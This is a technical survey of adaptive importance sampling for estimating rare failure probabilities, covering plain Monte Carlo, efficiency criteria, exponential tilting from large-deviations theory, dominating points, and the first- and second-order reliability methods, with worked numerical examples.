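# Adaptive importance sampling for rare failures: exponential tilting, the cross-entropy method and their successors

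## Estimating a rare failure probability by sampling from another distribution

Importance sampling estimates a quantity under one probability distribution using random samples from another. In reliability and safety work, engineers mainly use it to estimate the probability of a rare failure, such as a queue overflowing or an automated car crashing. If a system fails once in ten million simulator runs, an engineer who just runs the simulator and counts failures will usually see none in any practical number of runs. Importance sampling changes the distribution of the simulator's random inputs so that failures become common, then weights each failure to correct for the change.

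Choosing the changed distribution well can reduce the number of runs needed from a billion to fewer than a hundred, but a poor choice can produce a wrong answer with a small error bar. Since the 1970s, researchers have developed methods for choosing it, from formulas for simple random sums to trained neural networks. Many are adaptive, meaning they use the results of earlier runs to choose the distribution for later ones. The hardest setting is a large simulation program, where nobody knows in advance which combinations of random choices lead to failure.

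Herman Kahn and Gerald Goertzel wrote the two earliest papers on importance sampling that Andral (2022) found for *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*. They wrote them in June 1949, while studying how neutrons and gamma rays pass through thick shields. They first called the method "quota sampling", and the name "importance sampling" appeared in print in 1950.

### Plain Monte Carlo

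Let $X$ stand for all the random inputs of one run, $f$ for their probability density (the nominal distribution), and $A$ for the set of inputs that lead to failure. The failure probability is

$$p = P_f(X \in A) = \int_A f(x)\,dx .$$

Plain Monte Carlo draws $n$ independent inputs from $f$ and takes the fraction that fail. Each run contributes 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not, so a single contribution has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$, and the average of $n$ of them has variance $p(1-p)/n$. For a tiny $p$ the absolute error means little. What matters is the relative error, the estimator's standard deviation divided by $p$:

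$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} .$$

For a relative standard error of 0.1 when $p = 10^{-7}$, we need $n = (1-p)/(0.01\,p)$, or about $10^9$ runs. At one minute per run, that is roughly 1,900 years of computing. For any small $p$, a 10% error requires about 100 expected failures, $np$, so the number of runs grows as $1/p$. At this $p$, an engineer who stops at a million runs has a 90% chance of seeing no failures and estimating the probability as zero.

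Tighter accuracy requirements quickly increase the number of runs needed. Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, show that estimating a one-in-a-million probability with 1% relative error takes $10^{10}$ runs. Dorsman and Mandjes (2017), in *Stochastic Simulation*, require a 95% confidence interval with a half-width of 10% of $p$. Their formula gives about $384/p$ runs, or nearly four billion for $p = 10^{-7}$.

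### The identity and the estimator

Take any other density $g$, the proposal, and multiply and divide by it inside the integral:

$$p = \int_A \frac{f(x)}{g(x)}\, g(x)\,dx = E_g\!\left[\mathbf 1_A(X)\, w(X)\right], \qquad w(x) = \frac{f(x)}{g(x)} .$$

Here $\mathbf 1_A$ is 1 on failures and 0 elsewhere, and $w$ is the weight. The estimator draws $X_1, \dots, X_n$ from $g$ and averages the weights of the runs that fail:

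$$\hat p = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1_A(X_i)\, w(X_i) .$$

By the identity, each term has mean $p$, so the estimator is unbiased for every $n$, provided $g$ is positive wherever $f$ is positive and failure occurs. If $g$ is zero on part of the failure set, the average converges to the probability of the remaining part. On inputs that do not lead to failure, $g$ can take any value, including zero.

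An example adapted from Dorsman and Mandjes shows the gain. A machine breaks down on any given day with probability $10^{-8}$, and failure means a breakdown within the first ten days, so $p \approx 10^{-7}$. The proposal distribution raises the daily breakdown probability to 1/10, so 65% of runs fail. Apart from a negligible correction, a run that breaks down on day $k$ gets the weight $10^{-8}/(0.1 \times 0.9^{k-1})$, which rises from $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$ on day one to $2.6 \times 10^{-7}$ on day ten. About 70 runs are enough for a 10% relative error, whereas plain Monte Carlo needs about a billion.

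That figure comes from the variance,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac1n\left(\int_A \frac{f(x)^2}{g(x)}\,dx - p^2\right).$$

The integral is large when $g$ is much smaller than $f$ on some part of the failure set. Samples seldom land there, and those that do carry very large weights. The integral can even diverge. Suppose $f$ is the standard normal density, failure means $X \ge 4$, and $g$ is a normal density centred at 4 with variance below 1/2. Then $g$ is well centred, but its tail falls off so fast that $f^2/g$ grows without limit. The estimator is still unbiased, but its variance is infinite. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, writes that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but "can also give infinite variance".

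### The ideal proposal, and why nobody can use it

One proposal has no variance at all. It is the nominal distribution conditioned on failure,

$$g^*(x) = \frac{f(x)\,\mathbf 1_A(x)}{p} .$$

Under $g^*$ every run fails and every weight is $f/g^* = p$, so a single sample would give the exact answer. But computing that weight requires already knowing $p$. Kroese and colleagues point out that Markov chain methods can sometimes draw samples from $g^*$ without knowing $p$. These samples show what failures look like, but their average weight still can't be computed.

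The zero-variance distribution is still useful as a target. A good proposal should have the same shape as $f$ inside the failure set and as little mass as possible outside it. For the machine, $g^*$ spreads the breakdown almost evenly over the ten days, and the proposal with daily probability 1/10 approximates it fairly well. *Heavy Tails, Importance Sampling and Cross–Entropy* (Asmussen, Kroese and Rubinstein, 2003) describes getting as close as possible to this conditional distribution as the dominant way of constructing a proposal.

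"Close" needs a definition, and the literature mostly uses two. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from $g^*$ to $g$ is the expected log ratio of the densities, and the chi-squared divergence averages a squared ratio:

$$D(g^*\|g) = E_{g^*}\!\left[\log\frac{g^*(X)}{g(X)}\right], \qquad \chi^2(g^*\|g) = \int \frac{g^*(x)^2}{g(x)}\,dx - 1 .$$

Both are zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The chi-squared divergence is the one that measures the estimator's error. On the failure set $w = p\,g^*/g$, so dividing the estimator by $p$ gives the form that Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, work with:

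$$\frac{\hat p}{p} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{g^*(X_i)}{g(X_i)}, \qquad X_i \sim g .$$

Each ratio has mean $\int g^* = 1$. Its variance is its second moment minus 1, which is $\int (g^*)^2/g - 1$, the chi-squared divergence. Averaging $n$ independent ratios divides the variance by $n$, so

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2} = \frac{\chi^2(g^*\|g)}{n} .$$

This is exact. In plain Monte Carlo, $g = f$, so the ratio is $1/p$ on failures and the divergence is $(1-p)/p$, as before. For the machine, the divergence from $g^*$ to the nominal distribution is about ten million, while the divergence from $g^*$ to the proposal is 0.68, which is why the proposal needs only 70 runs.

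The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ is a weaker guide than the chi-squared divergence. It never exceeds $\log(1+\chi^2)$, so it is small whenever the chi-squared divergence is small, but the converse fails. For the overly narrow normal proposal above, $D$ is finite and the variance is infinite. People minimise $D$ anyway because it is much easier to handle. Kroese and colleagues note that minimising the variance directly is hard in general, while minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence has explicit solutions for several common families of distributions. Beh and colleagues show that a small $D$ also guarantees frequent failures under the proposal, because their probability is at least $e^{-D}$. For the machine, this lower bound is 62% and the actual probability is 65%. Their work builds on a result of Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis that relates the required sample size to $e^{D}$.

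### What counts as efficient

A relative error describes one problem. To compare methods, theorists take a family of problems in which failure becomes ever rarer and follow the error as $p$ falls to 0. Write $Z = \mathbf 1_A(X)\,w(X)$ for the contribution of one sample. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, go from variance to sample size with Chebyshev's inequality,

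$$P\big(|\hat p - p| > \delta p\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}{n\,\delta^2 p^2},$$

so $n = \mathrm{Var}(Z)/(\eta\,\delta^2 p^2)$ samples keep the chance of a relative miss larger than $\delta$ below $\eta$. With $\delta$ and $\eta$ fixed, only $\mathrm{Var}(Z)/p^2$, the square of the one-sample relative error, can change as failure becomes rarer.

An estimator has *bounded relative error* if

$$\limsup_{p\to 0} \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}{p^2} < \infty .$$

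A fixed number of samples is then enough, however rare the failure is. For the machine, lowering the daily breakdown probability from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-12}$ shrinks $p$ and all the weights by the same factor, so 70 runs still give a 10% error.

*Logarithmic efficiency* asks for a little less:

$$\lim_{p\to 0} \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}{p^{\,2-\varepsilon}} = 0 \quad\text{for every } \varepsilon > 0 .$$

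Under logarithmic efficiency, the required number of samples may grow without limit, but more slowly than any power of $1/p$. Plain Monte Carlo does not meet this criterion, since its relative error grows like $p^{-1/2}$. Dorsman and Mandjes give an example that is logarithmically efficient but does not have bounded relative error. In it, $p$ decays like $e^{-\gamma x}$ in some parameter $x$ while the variance decays like $x^k e^{-2\gamma x}$, so the relative variance grows like $x^k$. With $k = 1$, going from $p = 10^{-7}$ to $10^{-14}$ doubles the number of runs, whereas plain Monte Carlo would need ten million times as many. They regard the difference between the two criteria as minor in practice and recommend logarithmic efficiency because it is easier to check.

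These definitions vary somewhat between papers. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) adds a third criterion, stronger than both, which requires the relative error to vanish as $p$ does. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) requires a sample size polynomial in $\log(1/p)$, calls this an "efficiency certificate", and equates it with logarithmic efficiency. The certificate is slightly stronger, because a sample size of $e^{\sqrt{\log(1/p)}}$ would satisfy only logarithmic efficiency.

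Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, observe that efficient estimators are not easy to construct in practice, and study what happens under proposals that fall short of these standards. An engineer also has to estimate the unknown $\mathrm{Var}(Z)$ from the same samples as $p$. L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues, in *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation*, show that neither bounded relative error nor logarithmic efficiency ensures that this estimated variance is accurate. For a proposal that meets neither criterion, it can be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

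### A proposal that misses a failure region

Suppose $X$ is standard normal and the system fails when $X \ge 4$ or $X \le -4.04$. These events have probabilities $3.17 \times 10^{-5}$ and $2.67 \times 10^{-5}$, so the failure probability is $p = 5.84 \times 10^{-5}$. An engineer who knows only about the first failure region moves the mean of the proposal to 4 and leaves its variance at 1. For a normal distribution, this shift is equivalent to exponential tilting, which multiplies the density by $e^{\theta x}$ and renormalises. This is a rescaled version of an example from Bai and colleagues.

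A normal density is positive everywhere, so the support condition holds and the estimator is unbiased. But a sample from this proposal lands at or below $-4.04$ with probability $4.4 \times 10^{-16}$, which essentially never happens in 1,000 samples. The engineer gets an estimate near $3.17 \times 10^{-5}$, about 46% too low, but the relative error estimated from the scatter of the weights is 7%. Repeating the experiment with new random numbers gives nearly the same answer.

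The true relative error with 1,000 samples is above one million, while plain Monte Carlo's would be about 4. A sample reaches the second region only about once in two quadrillion draws, so no one will see it happen, but its weight would be at least $3 \times 10^{10}$ and the resulting "probability" would be in the tens of millions. These rare overestimates make the variance huge, but they also balance the usual underestimate, which keeps the estimator unbiased. An engineer who knew of both regions could draw half the samples from a normal centred at 4 and half from one centred at $-4.04$. The estimate would then be right, and its apparent relative error would again be 7%.

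Bai and colleagues observed the same pattern in a ten-step random walk that fails by crossing a barrier either above or below. With 10,000 samples aimed at the upper barrier, they wrongly estimated the failure probability as $9.43 \times 10^{-8}$, with a 95% interval of ±7%. Samples aimed at all the failure regions gave $1.93 \times 10^{-7}$, with a wider interval of ±12%.

They nevertheless argue that variance is too strict a standard, because it penalises a proposal for events that will not occur in any realistic experiment. They propose a criterion called probabilistic efficiency, which requires the estimate to be close to $p$ with high probability at a moderate sample size. They prove that, for a broad class of light-tailed problems, a proposal aimed only at the most likely failure region meets this criterion, because the other regions' share of $p$ vanishes as failure becomes rarer.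 An error of a factor of two is also arguably tolerable when the aim is to learn the order of magnitude of $p$.

However, convergence to this limit can be slow. If the two thresholds move outwards in proportion, the missed region's probability falls to a tenth of the found region's only when $p$ is around $10^{-51}$. The theorem also assumes that the engineer has found the most likely region, which is in doubt for an unfamiliar system. If the second threshold moves from $-4.04$ to $-3$, the missed region has probability 0.00135, but the estimate stays at $3.17 \times 10^{-5}$ with its 7% error and is now 44 times too low. Bai and colleagues leave ways of detecting such underestimates to future work. Detection from the output alone will be hard, because any statistic computed from those 1,000 samples would have the same value if $X \ge 4$ were the only way to fail.

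## Exponential tilting from large-deviations theory (1976–1990)

Moving the mean of a normal proposal to the edge of the failure region is the simplest case of exponential tilting. Tilting suits problems where failure means that the sum of many small random contributions is too large, as when claims exhaust an insurer's reserves. For such sums, large-deviations theory, the study of how quickly the probabilities of unusual averages decay, gives a formula for how far to tilt. Between 1976 and 1990, statisticians and electrical engineers proved that this tilt is close to the best possible if the failure set has the right shape.

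### The tilted density and the rate function

Let $X_1, \dots, X_m$ be independent with common density $f$ and mean $\mu$, and let $S_m$ be their sum. One run draws all $m$ of them, and the system fails when their mean reaches a level $a > \mu$, so $p = P_f(S_m \ge ma)$. The method starts from the cumulant generating function,

$$\psi(\theta) = \log E_f\!\left[e^{\theta X}\right],$$

which has to be finite for some positive $\theta$. It supplies the constant that makes the tilted density integrate to 1:

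$$f_\theta(x) = e^{\theta x - \psi(\theta)} f(x).$$

Differentiating $\psi$ shows that the mean of $f_\theta$ is $\psi'(\theta)$ and its variance is $\psi''(\theta)$. Since the variance is positive, $\psi'$ increases with $\theta$, so at most one tilt gives any particular mean. For a standard normal, $\psi(\theta) = \theta^2/2$ and $f_\theta$ is a normal density with mean $\theta$ and variance 1. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, $\psi(\theta) = -\log(1-\theta)$ and $f_\theta$ is again exponential, with mean $1/(1-\theta)$.

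If every $X_i$ comes from $f_\theta$, the weight of a run is the product of $m$ density ratios,

$$w = \prod_{i=1}^m \frac{f(X_i)}{f_\theta(X_i)} = e^{-\theta S_m + m\psi(\theta)} .$$

It depends on the run only through the sum. In a failing run $S_m$ is at least $ma$, so for positive $\theta$ no failure can have a weight above $e^{-m(\theta a - \psi(\theta))}$. The contribution of one run, $Z = \mathbf 1_A w$, therefore satisfies

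$$p = E_\theta[Z] \le e^{-m(\theta a - \psi(\theta))}, \qquad E_\theta[Z^2] \le e^{-2m(\theta a - \psi(\theta))} .$$

The natural choice of $\theta$ makes these bounds as small as possible. Fuh, Teng and Wang (2013), in *Efficient Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulation with Applications*, present the large-deviations tilt in this way, as the minimiser of an upper bound on the second moment. Setting the derivative of $\theta a - \psi(\theta)$ to zero gives $\psi'(\theta) = a$. The best tilt, $\theta_a$, is thus the one that moves the mean exactly to the failure level. The value of the maximum is the Cramér rate function,

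$$I(a) = \sup_\theta\{\theta a - \psi(\theta)\} = \theta_a a - \psi(\theta_a),$$

named after the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér. With this tilt, $p \le e^{-mI(a)}$ and $E[Z^2] \le e^{-2mI(a)}$.

### Proof of logarithmic efficiency

The second moment can never be smaller than $p^2$, so the upper bound is a good one if $p$ itself is not much smaller than $e^{-mI(a)}$. The tilted distribution also provides the lower bound on $p$. Write $\sigma^2 = \psi''(\theta_a)$. Under the tilt, $S_m$ has mean $ma$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt m$, so by the central limit theorem about 34% of runs end between $ma$ and $ma + \sigma\sqrt m$ when $m$ is large. All of these runs fail, and each has a weight of at least $e^{-mI(a) - \theta_a\sigma\sqrt m}$. Hence, for some constant $c$ slightly below 0.34,

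$$p \ge c\, e^{-mI(a) - \theta_a\sigma\sqrt m} .$$

The two bounds on $p$ together prove Cramér's theorem, that $-\log p / m$ tends to $I(a)$. They also settle the efficiency of the tilt. For any $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}{p^{2-\varepsilon}} \le \frac{E[Z^2]}{p^2}\,p^{\varepsilon} \le \frac{1}{c^2}\, e^{2\theta_a\sigma\sqrt m \,-\, \varepsilon m I(a)} .$$

As $m$ grows, the term in $m$ dominates the term in $\sqrt m$, so the right-hand side goes to zero, which is the definition of logarithmic efficiency.

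The number of runs grows much more slowly than this proof suggests. Guyader and Touchette (2020) note in *Efficient large deviation estimation based on importance sampling* that in some cases a number of runs proportional to $\sqrt m$ keeps the relative variance bounded, whereas plain Monte Carlo needs about $e^{mI(a)}$.

Suppose ten repairs each take an exponentially distributed time with a mean of one hour, and failure means a total of at least 40 hours. The tilt changes the mean repair time to four hours. The exact probability is $3.9 \times 10^{-9}$, and the tilted estimator reaches a 10% relative error in about 1,200 runs, compared with 25 billion for plain Monte Carlo. The rate function alone gives $e^{-10\,I(4)} \approx 10^{-7}$, which is 25 times too high because it captures the exponential decay but omits the factor multiplying it. The simulation accounts for that factor.

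### A failure at five standard deviations

For a standard normal variable $N$, every quantity has an explicit formula. Take $p = P(N \ge 5) = 2.87 \times 10^{-7}$. Tilting by $\theta$ moves the mean to $\theta$, and completing the square in the exponent gives the second moment that Fuh and colleagues use:

$$E_\theta[Z^2] = \int_5^\infty e^{-\theta x + \theta^2/2}\,\frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dx = e^{\theta^2} P(N \ge 5+\theta).$$

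At $\theta = 5$ the second moment is $e^{25}\,P(N \ge 10) = 5.49 \times 10^{-13}$. Dividing by $p^2 = 8.22 \times 10^{-14}$ gives 6.68, so the one-sample relative variance is about 5.7. Reaching a 10% relative error takes 100 times that many samples, or about 570, compared with $3.5 \times 10^8$ for plain Monte Carlo.

The same formula gives the cost of tilting too little or too much:

| Mean of the proposal | Share of samples that fail | Samples for a 10% error |
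|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain Monte Carlo) | 0.00003% | 350,000,000 |
| 3 | 2.3% | 6,000 |
| 4 | 16% | 1,100 |
| 5 | 50% | 570 |
| 6 | 84% | 900 |
| 7 | 98% | 4,000 |
| 10 | over 99.9999% | 120,000,000 |

Small errors in the choice of mean reduce efficiency only slightly. The variance-minimising mean is 5.10, slightly inside the failure region, as Fuh and colleagues show it must be, and it saves only about three samples. But a proposal that makes failure common can still be inefficient. With a mean of 10, practically every sample fails, yet the estimator is only about three times as efficient as plain Monte Carlo, because most of the nominal probability of failure lies just above 5, where a proposal centred at 10 almost never samples.

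Choi and Glynn work out what an engineer sees in these two situations with too few runs. If the tilt is too weak, no run fails and the estimate is zero, which at least is an obvious warning. If the tilt is too strong, the estimator converges to the probability of only the part of the failure set that the samples have reached. With 1,000 samples from the proposal centred at 10, the smallest is typically about 6.8, and the estimate is typically thousands of times too low. The relative error computed from the scatter of the weights cannot reveal this, because it never exceeds 100% for non-negative weights.

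A single tilted sample also cannot serve several failure levels. Glasserman and Juneja make this point for random walks, where a tilt is efficient only for the level it was designed for. Estimating $P(N \ge 10)$ to within 10% would take about 460 million samples from the proposal centred at 5, but fewer than 1,200 from one centred at 10. This matters when estimating a whole curve of failure probabilities against thresholds.

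### Why the relative error still grows

For a general level $a$, with the proposal centred at $a$, the ratio of the second moment to $p^2$ is

$$\frac{e^{a^2} P(N \ge 2a)}{P(N \ge a)^2} .$$

For large $x$, $P(N \ge x)$ is close to $e^{-x^2/2}/(x\sqrt{2\pi})$. Substituting this three times cancels all the exponentials:

$$\frac{e^{a^2}\, e^{-2a^2}/(2a\sqrt{2\pi})}{e^{-a^2}/(2\pi a^2)} = a\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}} .$$

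The approximation gives 6.3 at $a = 5$, where the exact value is 6.68, and 12.5 at $a = 10$, where the exact value is 12.7. The ratio has no upper limit, so the tilt does not have bounded relative error. But $a$ grows only like $\sqrt{2\log(1/p)}$, slower than any power of $1/p$. Even for a probability of $10^{-200}$, about 3,700 samples are enough for a 10% error.

Near the level, the weight falls off like $e^{-a(x-a)}$, so only samples within roughly $1/a$ of the boundary contribute much to the estimate, but the proposal spreads its samples over a width of about 1. When $a = 5$, only 8% of the samples land between 5 and 5.2, but on average they contribute 65% of the estimate. As $a$ grows, this strip gets thinner and more samples land beyond it, where they contribute little.

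Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, prove the same growth for curved failure boundaries in many dimensions. They shrink the noise variance $\varepsilon$ to zero instead of moving the boundary outwards, and the relative error of the shifted normal proposal then grows like $\varepsilon^{-1/4}$. In one dimension, their formula for the relative variance reduces to $a\sqrt{\pi/2}$. They confirm the rate on a small system of stochastic differential equations with 4,000 random inputs, down to a probability of $5 \times 10^{-203}$. They propose corrections for the curvature of the boundary that stop the growth.

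For sums, a tilt that changes during the run can remove the growth in relative error. *Efficient simulation of density and probability of large deviations of sum* (Dey, Juneja and Agarwal, 2012) describes a scheme by Blanchet, Leder and Glynn that resets the tilt before each draw so that the remaining terms have the mean needed to bring the total to the boundary. Runs then end close to the boundary, and the estimator has bounded relative error if the failure set is convex with a smooth boundary.

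### Siegmund's random walk

The early theory concerned a slightly different problem, in which the length of the run is random. Siegmund (1976), in *Importance Sampling in the Monte Carlo Study of Sequential Tests*, studied a random walk that starts at zero, drifts downwards on average and stops when it leaves an interval. The walk represents the running total in a sequential test, where a statistician collects data until the total crosses an upper or lower limit. The rare event is an exit at the top.

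If the walk stops after $T$ steps at the position $S_T$, its weight under a tilt $\theta$ is

$$w = e^{-\theta S_T + T\psi(\theta)} .$$

The random length $T$ adds variation to the weights. If $\psi(\theta)$ is positive, long runs get very large weights, and if it is negative, unusually short ones do. Siegmund removed the dependence on $T$ by choosing the positive $\theta^*$ at which $\psi(\theta^*) = 0$. The weight of a run that exits at the top is then $e^{-\theta^* S_T}$, which varies only with how far the last step overshoots the barrier. Siegmund proved that this choice is asymptotically optimal among tilts as the upper barrier goes to infinity.

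A queue is a convenient example because it cannot overshoot. Suppose it starts with one customer, and each event is an arrival with probability 1/3 or a departure with probability 2/3. Failure means reaching 21 customers before the queue empties, which has probability $1/(2^{21}-1)$, or $4.8 \times 10^{-7}$. The condition $\psi(\theta^*) = 0$ is $\tfrac13 e^{\theta^*} + \tfrac23 e^{-\theta^*} = 1$, so $e^{\theta^*} = 2$, and the tilt swaps the two probabilities. Each arrival now multiplies the weight by 1/2 and each departure by 2. A run that overflows has exactly 20 more arrivals than departures, so its weight is $2^{-20}$ whatever path it took. Half of the runs overflow, the relative variance is 1, and 100 runs give a 10% error. For a queue that overflows at 41 customers, where $p = 4.5 \times 10^{-13}$, 100 runs still give a 10% error. A single fixed tilt does have bounded relative error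 in this problem.

Sadowsky (1996), in *On Monte Carlo Estimation of Large Deviations Probabilities*, credits Siegmund with showing that for sums of fixed length, too, only the tilt $\theta_a$ is asymptotically optimal. In 1990, Bucklew, Ney and Sadowsky showed that $\theta_a$ remains the only optimal choice among all proposals that draw the terms independently from a common distribution, tilted or not. An engineer who draws the terms this way therefore gains nothing, on the exponential scale, by looking outside the tilted family.

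### Dominating points

In 1990, John Sadowsky and James Bucklew extended the method from a single threshold to failure sets in several dimensions. Suppose the $X_i$ are vectors and failure occurs when their sample mean falls in a set $A$. The rate function is defined as before, with $\theta \cdot x$ now an inner product. Large-deviations theory implies that when the sample mean lands in $A$, it almost always lands near the point $x_0$ of $A$ where $I$ is smallest. For standard normal vectors, this is the failure point closest to the origin. The proposal uses the tilt $\theta^*$ that moves its mean to $x_0$.

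If a run produces the mean $x$, its weight is

$$w = e^{-mI(x_0)}\, e^{-m\,\theta^*\cdot(x - x_0)} .$$

The one-dimensional proof used the fact that no failure has a weight above $e^{-mI(a)}$. Here the corresponding bound holds if $\theta^*\cdot(x - x_0) \ge 0$ for every $x$ in $A$. This means that the whole failure set lies on the far side of a plane through $x_0$. Such an $x_0$ is called a *dominating point*. A convex failure set normally has one, and Sadowsky and Bucklew proved that the tilt is then logarithmically efficient. For a set that needs several such points, they used a mixture of their tilts.

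Their theorem does not require independent terms either. As Guyader and Touchette explain, it is enough that the scaled cumulant generating function

$$\lambda(\theta) = \lim_{m\to\infty} \frac1m \log E\!\left[e^{m\,\theta\cdot M_m}\right]$$

exists and is well behaved, where $M_m$ is the quantity that decides failure. This includes averages along many Markov chains, processes in which each step depends only on the current state.

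### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A dominating point guarantees logarithmic efficiency, but some failure sets without one are harmless. Dieker and Mandjes (2003), in *On Asymptotically Efficient Simulation Of Large Deviation Probabilities*, found the exact condition for a single tilt. Under mild regularity assumptions, the tilt $\theta$ is logarithmically efficient if and only if

$$\inf_{x}\,[I(x) - \theta\cdot x] + \inf_{x\in A}\,[I(x) + \theta\cdot x] = 2\inf_{x\in A} I(x) .$$

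The left side is the exponential decay rate of the second moment, and the right side is that of $p^2$. If the rate function and the failure set satisfy certain convexity conditions, the only tilt that can meet this criterion is the one that large-deviations theory suggests.

For normal variables, where $I(x) = |x|^2/2$, the condition is that no failure point is closer to $-x_0$, the mirror image of $x_0$ through the origin, than $x_0$ is. If the system fails above 1 and below $-b$, the mirror image is $-1$, so the second region has to begin at $-3$ or further out. In the earlier example, with failures above 4 and below $-4.04$, the second region would have had to begin at $-12$ or further out.

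Sadowsky argues that higher moments of the weights matter as well as the second. Engineers usually stop simulating when the estimated variance is small enough, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on the fourth moment. Some proposals have a small variance but a fourth moment that blows up. Sadowsky proved that, under mild conditions on the failure set, a tilt keeps moments of every order under control if and only if the set has a dominating point. For the proposal centred at 5, the fourth moment is small enough that 570 samples estimate the second moment with a relative error of about 14%.

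Guyader and Touchette give two conditions that apply, under some technical assumptions, to any proposal, tilted or not. Failure must be typical under the proposal, and large weights must be rare enough that, for every $d > 0$, a failing run whose weight is $e^{md}$ times the typical one has a probability of at most about $e^{-2md}$. The squared weight then grows no faster than the probability shrinks, so such runs cannot dominate the second moment.

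The proposal centred at 10 fails the second condition by a wide margin. The variable $N$ has the same distribution as five times the mean of 25 standard normals, so $m = 25$. A sample near 5 has a weight $e^{50}$ times the typical one. This would be tolerable if the sample's probability were about $e^{-100}$, but the probability is much larger, at $e^{-12.5}$ on the exponential scale. Guyader and Touchette also used their conditions to construct efficient proposals that are not tilts, though the tilt remains the easiest to compute for ordinary sums.

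### What tilting requires

The engineer must know or be able to compute the moment generating function $E[e^{\theta X}]$, because every weight contains $\psi(\theta)$. The function must also be finite for some positive $\theta$, so the upper tail of the distribution must fall off at least exponentially. Log-normal and Pareto distributions, which are common models for insurance claims and file sizes, have infinite moment generating functions for every positive $\theta$, so they cannot be tilted towards large values. Even with a light tail, the tilted mean must be able to reach the failure level. Fuh and colleagues assume that the moment generating function tends to infinity at the edge of the range of $\theta$ where it is finite, and prove that a unique variance-minimising tilt then exists.

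The failure event also has to be simple enough to analyse. For the sum of ten repair times, solving $\psi'(\theta) = a$ gives the tilt $\theta$ directly. In a large simulator, the engineer may be able to tilt every random input, but the right amount for each depends on the most likely combination of inputs that causes failure. An optimiser can search for such a combination, but showing that it dominates requires knowledge of the whole failure set, and Li and colleagues describe this as hard to verify in high dimensions. They warn that if the point does not dominate, the shifted proposal can have a larger variance than plain Monte Carlo.

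## Sampling around the most probable failure point (from 1974)

For a sum of random terms, large-deviations theory gives the tilt directly. No such formula exists when failure depends on a numerical model, as for a bridge under random loads. Structural engineers therefore search for the most probable failure point, the failing input with the highest nominal density. They call it the design point, and physicists who study random fluctuations call it the instanton. At first engineers estimated the failure probability from the shape of the failure set around this point, without any sampling. Later they centred a proposal there, which is again an exponential tilt. In 2026 two research groups worked out how to correct this proposal for the curvature of the failure boundary.

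### Finding the design point

The engineer first rewrites every random input as a standard normal variable. Independent inputs $x_i$ with distribution functions $F_i$ become $u_i = \Phi^{-1}(F_i(x_i))$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For example, if a repair time is exponentially distributed with a mean of one hour, a five-hour repair becomes $u = 2.47$. If the inputs are dependent, $F_i$ is replaced by the distribution function of $x_i$ conditional on the previous inputs. A log-normal input cannot be tilted towards large values directly, but it can be written as the exponential of a normal variable, whose mean the engineer can shift.

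The density of independent standard normals is proportional to $e^{-|u|^2/2}$, so the most probable failure point is the failing point nearest the origin. Let $h(u)$ be the failure score and $z$ the threshold for failure. The search is then a constrained optimisation:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u |u| \quad\text{subject to}\quad h(u) \ge z, \qquad \beta = |u^*| .$$

A standard algorithm replaces $h$ by its linear approximation at the current point $u_k$ and jumps to the nearest point on the resulting flat boundary:

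$$u_{k+1} = \frac{\nabla h(u_k)\cdot u_k + z - h(u_k)}{|\nabla h(u_k)|^2}\,\nabla h(u_k).$$

Each step costs one evaluation of the score and its gradient. For a well-behaved score, a handful of steps is enough.

### The first-order and second-order formulas

Engineers call $\beta$ the reliability index. Cornell's earlier index, from 1969, divided the mean of a safety margin by its standard deviation, and its value depended on how the engineer wrote the margin. Suppose a beam's strength has mean 20, its load has mean 10, and both have standard deviation 2. With the margin "strength minus load", the index is 3.54. With "strength over load, minus one", linearised at the means, it is 2.24, although the beam fails in the same cases. The corresponding failure probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.013. Hasofer and Lind (1974), in *Exact and Invariant Second-Moment Code Format*, removed this dependence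 by measuring the distance to the failure boundary itself, which is 3.54 for both margins.

The first-order reliability method (FORM) replaces the boundary by its tangent plane at $u^*$. The component of $u$ along the direction of $u^*$ is standard normal, so the probability of landing beyond the plane is

$$p_{\text{FORM}} = \Phi(-\beta),$$

as *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012) sets out. In a soil-engineering example from *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025), a search of six iterations found $\beta = 2.74$ and hence a probability of $3.07 \times 10^{-3}$. Ten million plain Monte Carlo runs gave $2.87 \times 10^{-3}$.

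A curved boundary needs a correction, which Karl Breitung published in 1984. Rotate the coordinates so that one axis points from the origin to $u^*$, and let $v_1, \dots, v_d$ be the remaining coordinates. Near $u^*$ the boundary is approximately a parabola at height $\beta + q(v)$, with $q(v) = \tfrac12\sum_i k_i v_i^2$. The curvature $k_i$ is positive if the boundary bends away from the origin. A point at height $y$ above the parabola has the density

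$$\frac{e^{-\beta^2/2}}{(2\pi)^{(d+1)/2}}\; e^{-\beta y}\; e^{-\frac12\sum_i(1+\beta k_i)v_i^2}\; e^{-\frac12(q(v)+y)^2} .$$

When $\beta$ is large, almost all failures have small $q$ and $y$, so the last factor is close to 1. Dropping it and integrating over $y > 0$ and all $v$ gives the second-order reliability method (SORM):

$$p_{\text{SORM}} = \frac{e^{-\beta^2/2}}{\beta\sqrt{2\pi}}\prod_{i=1}^d \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\beta k_i}} .$$

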